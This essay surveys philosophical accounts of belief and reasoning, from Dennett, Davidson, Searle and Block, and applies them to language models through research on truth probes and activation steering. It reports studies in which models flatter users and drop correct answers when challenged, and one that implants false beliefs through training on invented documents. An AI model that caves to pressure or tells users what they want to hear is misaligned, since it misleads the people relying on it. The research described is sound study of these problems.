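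Dennett built on this distinction and used "opinion" for the state that begins when someone assents to a sentence. In his narrower sense of the word, a dog has beliefs but no opinions.

Dennett illustrates the difference with the purchase of a boat. A broker may find a boat that meets every requirement on a buyer's list, but the buyer still has to decide whether to buy it. Once he has decided, he is committed unless he backs out of the deal, even if his desire for the boat fades. In the same way, a person may have all the evidence she needs for a conclusion and still not have made up her mind. Once she has, she may stand by her conclusion even when she feels less sure of it. Her opinion, in Dennett's sense, may even conflict with her beliefs, as when an air passenger sincerely agrees that flying is safe but grips the armrests at every bump.

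Neither the thermostat nor the chess program assents to sentences, so neither has opinions in this sense. A language model does produce sentences, but one can produce a sentence without assenting to it, as an actor does when he says his lines. Dennett also takes assent to rest on beliefs of the simpler kind, so a machine that produced sentences without having such beliefs would fit awkwardly into his account.

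The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a different distinction, between belief and acceptance, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when you consider the matter, whether or not you are willing to act on it. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. We can choose what to accept but not what to feel convinced of. Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004) gives the example of a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent without believing it. She might use his innocence as a premise in court but not when deciding whether to lend him money.

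The lawyer's assumption meets one of Cummins's conditions for belief, since it is available as a premise. It doesn't meet the other, because she will keep defending her client even if the evidence against him mounts. A program can do something similar by using a stored statement in one task and ignoring it in the next. Unlike most programs, though, the lawyer has a reason for her policy and could give it up. By Cohen's definition, a machine that feels nothing has no beliefs, however well it uses its premises.

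### Davidson's argument from surprise

Donald Davidson made the strictest demand on believers. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Davidson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised to find that things are not as he took them to be.
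2. To be surprised, he must realise that what he believed before was false.
3. To realise this, he needs the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false depending on how things are.
4. Only a creature that communicates in language has this concept.
5. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

In support of step 4, Davidson said that when two people talk about the same thing, each can compare his view with the other's. This lets them grasp the idea that things are a certain way whatever either of them thinks. He admitted that he didn't know how to show that people can't acquire the idea any other way.

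Animals provide an obvious objection. The philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a cat. The cat seems to be heading for an oak but at the last moment runs up a maple. The dog barks up the oak, and we naturally say that it thinks the cat is there. If the cat then moves in the maple, the dog runs across. It no longer believes the cat is in the oak, but it need not have thought that it was wrong. So it seems possible to revise a belief without thinking about beliefs, and step 2 looks doubtful unless "surprise" means something more sophisticated than what the dog feels. If it does, step 1 needs a better defence.

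Davidson asked in return what exactly the dog believes. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? He thought a belief gets its particular content from its place among many others, such as beliefs about what trees are, and the dog doesn't have those. This is a real difficulty, but it may show only that our sentences describe the dog's belief too precisely. McCarthy made this allowance for his thermostat. He said it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

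Young children raise a further problem for Davidson's argument. In an experiment Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children heard about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Most three-year-olds say the boy will look in the new cupboard, so they don't seem to understand that he has a false belief. Yet they surely believe that the chocolate is in the new cupboard. Some later experiments, which measure where infants look, suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier, though other laboratories have struggled to repeat some of these results. If three-year-olds lack the concept of belief, they seem to have beliefs without it, and if infants have the concept before they can talk, step 4 is false.

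If Davidson is right, neither the thermostat nor the chess program has any beliefs. McCarthy agreed that the machines people had found it useful to build rarely have beliefs about beliefs. He thought programs would need such beliefs to reason about what they didn't know and where to find it.

### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), concerns content. He imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the symbols with those in the book and follows the rules to pass out answers that are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If someone tells him in English about a customer who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, he understands that the customer didn't eat it. If the story is in Chinese,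 he can give the same answer without knowing that anyone has mentioned a hamburger.

Searle later set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal: they specify what to do with symbols according to their shape or form.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to produce content.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

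The room supports premise 3. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system that answers the questions, like the processor in a computer. The system that understands Chinese also includes the rule book, the symbols and the paper he works on. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

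This answer assumes that if a system inside Searle understood Chinese, he would too, which isn't obvious. Suppose he memorises rules for transforming strings of digits that, without his knowing it, encode chess positions. Someone who knows the code could have a good game against him, although he wouldn't know he was playing. Cummins makes a related distinction about ordinary computers, where the file containing a chess program is data for the interpreter that reads and runs it, but not for the chess program itself. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the system is ignorant of it, but the reply doesn't prove that the system understands it either. Searle can respond that the digits are about chess only because his opponent takes them to be, and defenders of the system have to explain what else could give its symbols a meaning.

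According to the robot reply, a program's symbols could have meaning if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because its symbol for a hamburger could then be connected with real hamburgers. Searle answers that this already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He also argues that if he were working inside the robot, the cameras would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know what those meant either. He is right about the concession, because anyone who relies on the robot reply has given up the claim that the right program is enough by itself. But his point about the cameras has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since it concerns what Searle could learn inside the robot, not what the robot's states are about. Dennett's improved thermostat suggests how connections with the world might gradually give a machine's states a definite content.

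If Searle's argument succeeds, it applies to opinions and reasoning alike. An opinion needs content in order to be true or false. An inference also needs it, since it goes from one thing that is supposedly so to another. Searle might follow a rule that turns the Chinese for "All ducks swim" and "This is a duck" into the Chinese for "This swims", but he wouldn't have concluded anything about ducks. Someone who uses "reasoning" for any process that reliably turns true sentences into further true ones could say that the room reasons but has no opinions. (Searle himself both reasons and has opinions while he works, but they concern shapes and rules.)

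Searle argued only that running a program isn't enough for having opinions, which leaves open whether a machine that runs one could have them for some other reason. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks because of its particular causal powers, and he allowed that an artificial machine with equivalent powers could think too. To show that a particular machine has no opinions, someone would have to show that nothing else about it, such as its connections with the things its words seem to describe, gives its states content.

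### Shared and disputed conditions

The accounts largely agree on what an ordinary opinion is like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the last two of these conditions to most accounts:

- It persists when its holder isn't using it.
- It has content, so it can be true or false.
- It normally responds to evidence, as when someone sees rain and comes to believe that it is raining.
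- It guides action, so that its holder tends to do what would satisfy his desires if it were true. Cohen is an exception, since he doesn't require a believer to be willing to act on what he feels to be true.
- It serves as a fixed point in reasoning about related matters. McCarthy waived this for his thermostat, which is a good reason to doubt the example.

They disagree on whether an opinion also requires the following:

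- **A stored representation with the same content.** Fodor and Cummins require one, at least for explicit beliefs. Dennett and Schwitzgebel don't.
- **Conscious experience.** Cohen requires a disposition to feel that something is true. Schwitzgebel requires conscious dispositions for a clear case of belief but not for belief*. McCarthy and Dennett require neither.
- **Language.** Davidson requires it for any belief, and Dennett only for what he calls opinions.
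- **The concept of belief.** Only Davidson insists on it.
- **Something besides a program to supply content.** Searle requires causal powers equivalent to the brain's. Dennett looks to the many ways in which a system's states are connected with its surroundings.

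## Whether language models hold opinions

A sincere-sounding sentence from a language model is weak evidence that the model holds an opinion. On request, a model will write one letter urging the council to close an old bridge and another urging it to keep the bridge open, and both may begin "I firmly believe". We can't conclude that the model holds both opinions, or that it holds one and is lying in the other letter. A debater can also argue either side, but we can usually find out what she thinks in other ways, for instance by seeing whether she drives over the bridge. For a model, a pattern in what it writes over many conversations may be better evidence than a single sentence.

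Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give further reasons for caution. Training on users' ratings makes models better at telling people what they want to hear. The standard ways of getting honest answers from people don't carry over either. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer her a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which she picks. A model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model, where researchers can read every number and change any of them. (Models now use software and carry out long tasks, so there is more behaviour to go on than there was in 2024.)

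### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it computes anew for each text. A truth probe is a small, separate program that uses only these activations to predict whether a sentence is true.

To build one, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true and half false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They fed each one to a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, because by then the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. In the model they studied most closely, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient,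 adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations minus their averages over the training sentences, and w is the list of coefficients. If there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the coefficients were 2 and −1, the total would be 2.5 and the probability about 0.92. Training adjusts the coefficients until the probabilities match the researchers' labels as closely as possible. Researchers call w a "truth direction" because true sentences tend to produce activations that lie further along it.

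They then test the probe on new sentences. Poulis and colleagues trained their probe on 1,116 sentences about cities and tested it on another 478. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that ranks every false sentence above every true one scores 0.

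A high score shows that the activations carry information about whether the sentence is true, but that isn't enough for an opinion. A tree has no opinions about past droughts, even though its rings carry information about them that a trained person can read.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

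Accuracy requires that what we read off the representation be mostly true on matters where the model ought to know the answer. An accurate representation would mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. False opinions are still opinions, but Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for the requirement. The first is that we have to start with easy cases. If we were learning to interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we would assume they were right about whether there are chairs in the room before we asked about monetary policy. The second is that they want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs would do that.

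In any set of undisputed sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe meant to detect truth might have found one of these instead.

The second standard, coherence, is that the representation should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". It fails if it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd. The standard is too weak by itself, because a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

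Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs should work whatever the subject, so a truth direction that works for numbers should also work for cities and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly about what is useful to us. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they say, it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. That seems right, so a failure of uniformity counts against the probe more than against the claim that the model holds opinions.

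The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text, as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the representation was probably unused, like the tree's rings. This example is imaginary, and real tests have mostly been simpler.

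None of the four standards requires a representation to last, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must remain stable over time. But an opinion has to last, so a representation could meet all four standards and still be only a passing judgement.

### What the probes have found

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a truth probe that was very accurate on their own sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that these sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes were not detecting truth.

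Poulis and colleagues partly explain this failure. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities is almost perfect on them from the fourth layer. But from layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated sentences is close to 0, which means it consistently ranks the false ones as more likely to be true. It may be responding to whether the sentence pairs a city with its own country. That would explain the reversal, because "Paris is not in France" contains the right pair but is false, while "Paris is not in Australia" contains a wrong pair but is true. By the middle layers the probe works on both kinds of sentence. The model therefore seems to represent something closer to truth, but only after several stages of processing, so researchers who probe only the earlier layers will miss it.

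A year earlier, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues had questioned the pessimistic conclusion, suspecting that success with negation depends more on the model than on the design of the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao's truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations on the training sentences, but less well to harder quiz and exam questions. Bao and colleagues counted a probe as generalising to negations if its AUROC was above 0.5, a generous standard because random guessing scores 0.5.

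The newer study also tested harder sentences, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The model has to count to assess this, though it needs no new facts. A probe trained on such sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on these lists of five. Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes did well on "37 + 15 = 52" but not on sums with two or three operations, and training on sums with two operations didn't help much on sums with three.

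These failures don't show that the model lacks opinions. Someone who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" usually has no view on whether it is correct until she works it out. If the model hasn't worked it out by the final full stop, there is no judgement for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues also point out that the model might encode truth in a way a linear probe can't detect. They didn't compare the probes' results with the answers the models gave, and their four models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

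The truth direction also depends on the instructions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about a city, the best truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the sentence alone, at least in the early and middle layers. No single direction can therefore be where the model stores its opinion about a city such as Paris. Perhaps a model that has to assess a sentence does something different from one that only reads it, as Frege distinguished judging a thought from grasping it.

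Poulis and colleagues summarise other recent studies, which have mixed results. Schouten and others (2025) found that placing a premise before a sentence can change the probe's classification of it. If the premise is evidence, this is welcome, because opinions should respond to evidence. Haller and others (2025) found that probes were more fragile than people had assumed when statements were reworded. Ying and others (2026) found that probes carry over less well between types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional truth.

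Evidence that models use these representations comes from interventions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, and shifted its activations along the truth direction before it answered. The model then tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. So the model was using the representation, though the task was only to say "true" or "false". The evidence would be stronger if the same shift also changed the model's practical advice, such as whether to take an umbrella.

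### Rewording, pressure and competing answers

We normally expect someone with an opinion to give much the same answer however we phrase the question. Paul Röttger and colleagues tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using a popular quiz of 62 political statements. Models gave different answers when the researchers reworded the statements, when they changed the instruction that forced the model to choose an option, and when they let it answer freely. A score on such a quiz is therefore weak evidence of a model's political views, if it has any.

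*Are You Sure?* (2023), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, examined what happens when a user expresses doubt. Ten models did seven classification tasks, and after each answer the researchers replied with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time, and their accuracy dropped by 17 per cent, although the challenge contained almost no evidence. A machine that reverses itself this easily gives us little reason to think it holds an opinion. But a reversal doesn't prove that it had none, since people also give way under pressure, sometimes out of politeness while privately keeping their opinion. The models in both studies are now old, and the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

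More favourable evidence comes from attempts to give models new opinions. Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that all presupposed the same false claim. They tested whether the models relied on the claim in estimates only indirectly related to it, and whether they stood by it when challenged. The models often treated the claim much like ordinary knowledge. Stating the claim in the prompt or editing the weights directly didn't have this effect, and claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile. So training can produce a state that lasts, affects answers to related questions and survives some argument, which is much of what we expect of a human opinion.

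In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside models under pressure. They used two larger models, Google's Gemma-3 27B and Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, and factual questions that the models could already answer. Before each question they inserted a false suggestion, for example that George Auriol worked in London, though he worked in Paris. The model then wrote out some reasoning and gave a final answer.

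While the model wrote, the researchers copied its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a separate run of the same model. That run was given the words "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the copied activations replacing those for "x". If it went on to mention Paris, they counted Paris as present in the activations. They measured an answer's dominance as the proportion of places where it turned up. The score is the true answer's dominance minus the false answer's, so a positive score means the true answer was more dominant. The table gives median scores for 300 questions.

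| What came with the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, asserted as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post or similar | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to an encyclopedia or similar | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
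| The same, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the false answer affected the models much more than mentioning it, so they weren't just echoing a word they had seen. A reliable source influenced both models more than an unreliable one. Llama shifted less than Gemma throughout, and an encyclopedia influenced it hardly more than a bare assertion did.

To test whether these states influence the answer, the researchers took activations that encoded the answer the model hadn't chosen and added them repeatedly while it was reasoning. They did this for the factual questions and for puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Depending on the model and task, the intervention shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, where chance would be 50. A shift counted even if the model's answer stayed the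 same, so the result shows that the states have influence but not how often that influence was decisive.

"Belief" is too strong a word for these states, though Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use it because the states guide what the model does. They decoded "Paris" or "London", and neither is by itself an opinion about where anyone worked. A model might represent London in order to reject it, though averaging over all of the reasoning makes this less of a problem. The model was also instructed to treat the user as authoritative, so if it answers "London" it may be like Frankish's lawyer, who uses her client's innocence as a premise without believing in it. And since the experiment follows a model through one answer, it is better evidence of how a model settles a question than of what it believes afterwards.

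The researchers also gave the models 30 examples labelled with low, middle or high dominance scores, without explaining the labels, and asked them to label new cases. On the factual questions, the models labelled 42 to 54 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This suggests that the models have some access to their own states. That access falls well short of the concept of belief that Davidson required, because a model could learn to sort the cases without any idea that its state might be mistaken.

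### Arguments for and against attributing opinions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding a concept such as "Paris" in a model isn't enough to establish what the model believes. If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole content, we also need to know the model's attitude to it. For an AI system, believing that there has been an earthquake is very different from having an earthquake as a goal, or from only supposing there has been one to see what would follow.

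The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers work on "thought logging", which means building a system to record all of an AI's most relevant attitudes as they change. He places lasting beliefs in a model's weights and judgements in its activations. By that division, the experiments on activations have mostly studied judgements. He also allows for "generalized" attitudes, which needn't belong to a mind. He thinks even a thermostat may have these, so finding them in a language model would do little to establish whether it holds opinions in the ordinary sense.

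In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Levinstein make a qualified case for going further. They divide the question into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act on them. On the first, they argue that language models meet key conditions of each of the main theories of representation. According to these theories, one thing represents another by carrying information about it, having the right causal connection to it, mirroring its structure, or having the function of standing for it. One much-discussed example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations, although nobody had shown it a board.

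Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant about dispositions to act, and say that the data is "not decisive". Their hesitation is reasonable, because the Othello model represents where the pieces are, but so does a map, and we want to know whether the model is guided by the position as a player is guided by what she thinks. Existing interventions provide some evidence that it is.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, that can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes this claim and criticises their view, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. Their argument starts from how we make sense of a chatbot in practice. We take it to have understood the question, to know certain facts and to be trying to answer, and these attributions support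 one another. Cappelen and Dever also think traditional theories of mind and language are modelled too closely on human beings.

Talking about a chatbot's beliefs is useful, since nobody explains its answers by going through billions of multiplications. But, as with McCarthy's time-sharing system, this usefulness doesn't show that the chatbot has beliefs. It is also hard to compare models with humans if a model's political views vary with the wording of a quiz. Someone could accept that a model believes Paris is in France without accepting that its mental life is on a par with ours.

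In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether models merely pass on what people have written. A library contains many claims but has no opinions, because its books mean what their authors meant. The comparison is harder to apply when a model introduces a new name, as in their example of a model that uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. No earlier author used the name that way, so the model can't simply have inherited its meaning. The easiest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

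For anyone who shares Dennett's general approach, this is direct evidence that models have beliefs and desires, but it will be less convincing to those who require more than a good explanation of behaviour. The case concerns intentions more directly than opinions, although it is hard to see how a model could intend to refer to Robespierre without believing anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. If so, a model that produces "The bridge is safe" hasn't said that the bridge is safe, and the sentence can't express an opinion. The model might still have opinions, just as Malcolm's dog may think that the cat is up the oak tree although its barks have no literal meaning. But we would have lost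 our main reason for suspecting that the model has any.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the "super-autocomplete" objection confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, whether or not they were right, but people still keep track of the truth in many matters because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of where cities are helps a model predict text about them. The reply defeats the objection, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

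In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Murray Shanahan warns against taking talk of belief too seriously for simple chatbots, because they can't take full part in the human practice of calling things true and false. A person can look to see whether a bridge is open, for example, and change their mind if it isn't. Shanahan adds that more literal talk of belief becomes increasingly legitimate as developers give models ways to consult the outside world. Many chatbots now search the web or run a program to check a claim, so by his standard the case for attributing beliefs to them is stronger than it was for simple chatbots.

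The case that language models hold opinions is strongest for plain facts that appear throughout the training data, such as where Paris is, as Schwitzgebel suggested. In the models that researchers have probed, activations differ between true and false sentences about such facts, including negated ones. On any account of opinion that doesn't require consciousness, language or special causal powers, a large model comes close to having opinions about these facts. There is much less reason to think that a model has an opinion about whether a council should close a bridge.

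### Whose opinion it would be

Suppose that a model's training data gives the weight limit on a certain bridge as 40 tonnes. When asked in a new conversation, the model gives that figure. A haulage manager then pastes in a notice that inspectors have cut the limit to 18 tonnes, and asks for a route for a 25-tonne lorry. The model gives a route that avoids the bridge by using the motorway. Next, the manager asks the model to play Walter, a retired driver who dismisses inspectors and insists that the bridge will take 60 tonnes. As Walter, the model writes that the limit has always been 60 tonnes and always will be.

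What "the model" thinks the limit is depends on whether "the model" means the weights, the conversation or the character. The answer is 40 for the weights, 18 for the conversation and 60 for the character.

One reason to attribute a language model's opinions to its weights is that the weights last. Nothing else could hold an opinion between conversations, and the model's tendency to say that the limit is 40 is as steady as a sleeping person's opinion that 391 isn't prime. But the weights don't change when the manager pastes in the notice that the limit is 18. While the model sends his lorry round by the motorway in one conversation, it may use the same weights to tell another haulier that the limit is 40. If the opinion belongs to the weights, the model still thought the limit was 40 while it planned a route on the basis that it was 18.

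In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity bound to the conversation and the memory it provides, rather than to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs", meaning that their behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not they really believe anything. On this view, the entity in the manager's conversation has a quasi-belief that the limit is 18 tonnes, because it accepted the notice and chose the route accordingly. If the manager comes back to the same conversation next month, the notice will still be in the context. Nothing happens in between, but opinions can persist without activity, as they do when a person sleeps.

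The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the sense of talking to one lasting partner as an illusion, because successive replies may come from different computers in different places. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that an online shopping cart also runs on many machines, yet we still treat it as real because it reliably keeps what we put in it. The comparison shows that something can persist while moving between computers, but not that it has opinions, since nobody thinks the cart does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the exchange and leaves out phenomenology, or what the experience is like. The complaint matters most to those who think an opinion requires a feeling of conviction.

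*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which the speaker is a fictional character. If that is right, Walter thinks the limit is 60 only within the fiction, just as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street only within the stories, and the polite assistant who recommended the motorway holds that opinion in the same sense.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposite view, that characters can really have minds. It argues that a character emerges from what the user and the model do together, and has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour. It compares a conversation with a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which several players jointly create a character's words and deeds. It rejects the idea that the user is only pretending, like the castaway in *Cast Away* who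 talks to a volleyball called Wilson, and the idea that a model with a mind is simulating a character without one.

Walter is still a poor candidate. If the manager writes "Seriously, can I send the lorry over?", the model will presumably answer no and drop the figure of 60 tonnes, though nobody has argued against it. An opinion that lasts only as long as the game looks more like a supposition. The assistant is a better candidate, because training has made it the character the model plays by default, and its figure of 18 tonnes affects where a real lorry goes. But the assistant's opinion is hard to tell apart from the conversation's, and we may not need to choose between them.

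Researchers could probe the model while it writes as Walter to see whether its activations still mark "The limit is 18 tonnes" as true. If they do, there would be reason to say that something in the conversation still holds that opinion, even though Walter does not. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because even the question "Is the following correct?" changes the truth direction, and an instruction to play Walter might well change it too.

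## What it takes to reason

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that reasoning is just reckoning, by which he meant adding and subtracting ideas as well as numbers. In one of his examples, a man sees something indistinct in the distance and has the idea of a body. As he gets nearer, he sees it move about and adds the idea of life, and when he hears it speak, he adds the idea of reason. Together, these make up the idea of a man. Hobbes thought names add up to statements in a similar way, and statements to arguments.

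Comparing reasoning to addition doesn't explain why some inferences are valid and others aren't. "All ducks swim" and "This is a duck" imply "This swims", but "All ducks swim" and "This swims" don't imply "This is a duck". Still, the comparison suggested that a machine might reason, since machines could already add. Blaise Pascal had built an adding machine in the 1640s, and he remarked that what it did came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it showed no sign of a will.

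### The Logic Theorist

Three centuries later, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. One theorem says that if a statement implies its own negation, the statement is false. The program started from the axiom that if "p or p" is true, then p is true:

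(p ∨ p) → p

It put "not p" in place of p throughout:

(¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p

*Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not p, or q", so "not p, or not p" is another way of writing "p implies not p". Replacing one with the other gives the theorem:

(p → ¬p) → ¬p

Most theorems need more steps than this, and at every step the program had many things to try. It usually worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It also checked whether formulas were roughly similar before trying to match them, to save time on hopeless cases. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and one of its proofs was neater than the original.

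In January 1956, before the program had run on a computer, Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. They called it that because people have to think to prove theorems, and because the program went about it somewhat as people do, by breaking a problem into smaller ones and using rules of thumb to decide what to try. Searching through all possible proofs would eventually have proved the same theorems, but it would have taken far too long.

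The second reason is better. A few years later the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all the theorems of this type in *Principia*'s opening chapters within minutes. It followed a systematic procedure that can't fail on such theorems but has little in common with how a person searches for a proof. Anyone who judged only by results would have to call Wang's program the better thinker.

### A machine with every reply ready

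In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would converse as well as anyone could ask without reasoning at all. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keeps those in which the second party's remarks are sensible. To make the remarks consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the conversations they keep. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types.

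The list would be absurdly long. Suppose that a conversation has only 1,000 characters, about half a page, and uses an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

27^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^(1000 × 1.431) = 10^1431.

Nearly all the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^1000 were a sensible conversation, there would still be 10^431 conversations to store, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's own estimate, for a full hour, is 10^1500 conversations. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that a conversation contains a hundred of them.

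By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, and he says that his machine has the intelligence of a toaster. His argument is short:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type.
2. The machine has no thought or reason.
3. So being able to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for thought or reason.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies rule out intelligence, not that a thinker has to work as we do. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us, and then found that their minds processed information quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinistic to decide that they had never been intelligent.

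To support the second premise, Block describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once, one as White and the other as Black, by repeating each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but the brilliance is the grandmasters', just as a clever pun from the machine is really some programmer's. Block adds that the real trouble is that the machine only looks things up. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks intelligence requires a certain richness of processing, perhaps involving general principles for learning and solving problems, and admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. He doesn't need to, because we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better one.

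Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, any machine with that capacity would be intelligent, including one that nobody could build. He also looks for ways to shrink the list, such as storing the conversations as a branching tree with a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's sentences multiply. But if half of the hundred sentences are the interrogator's, the tree still has (10^15)^50, or 10^750, branches.

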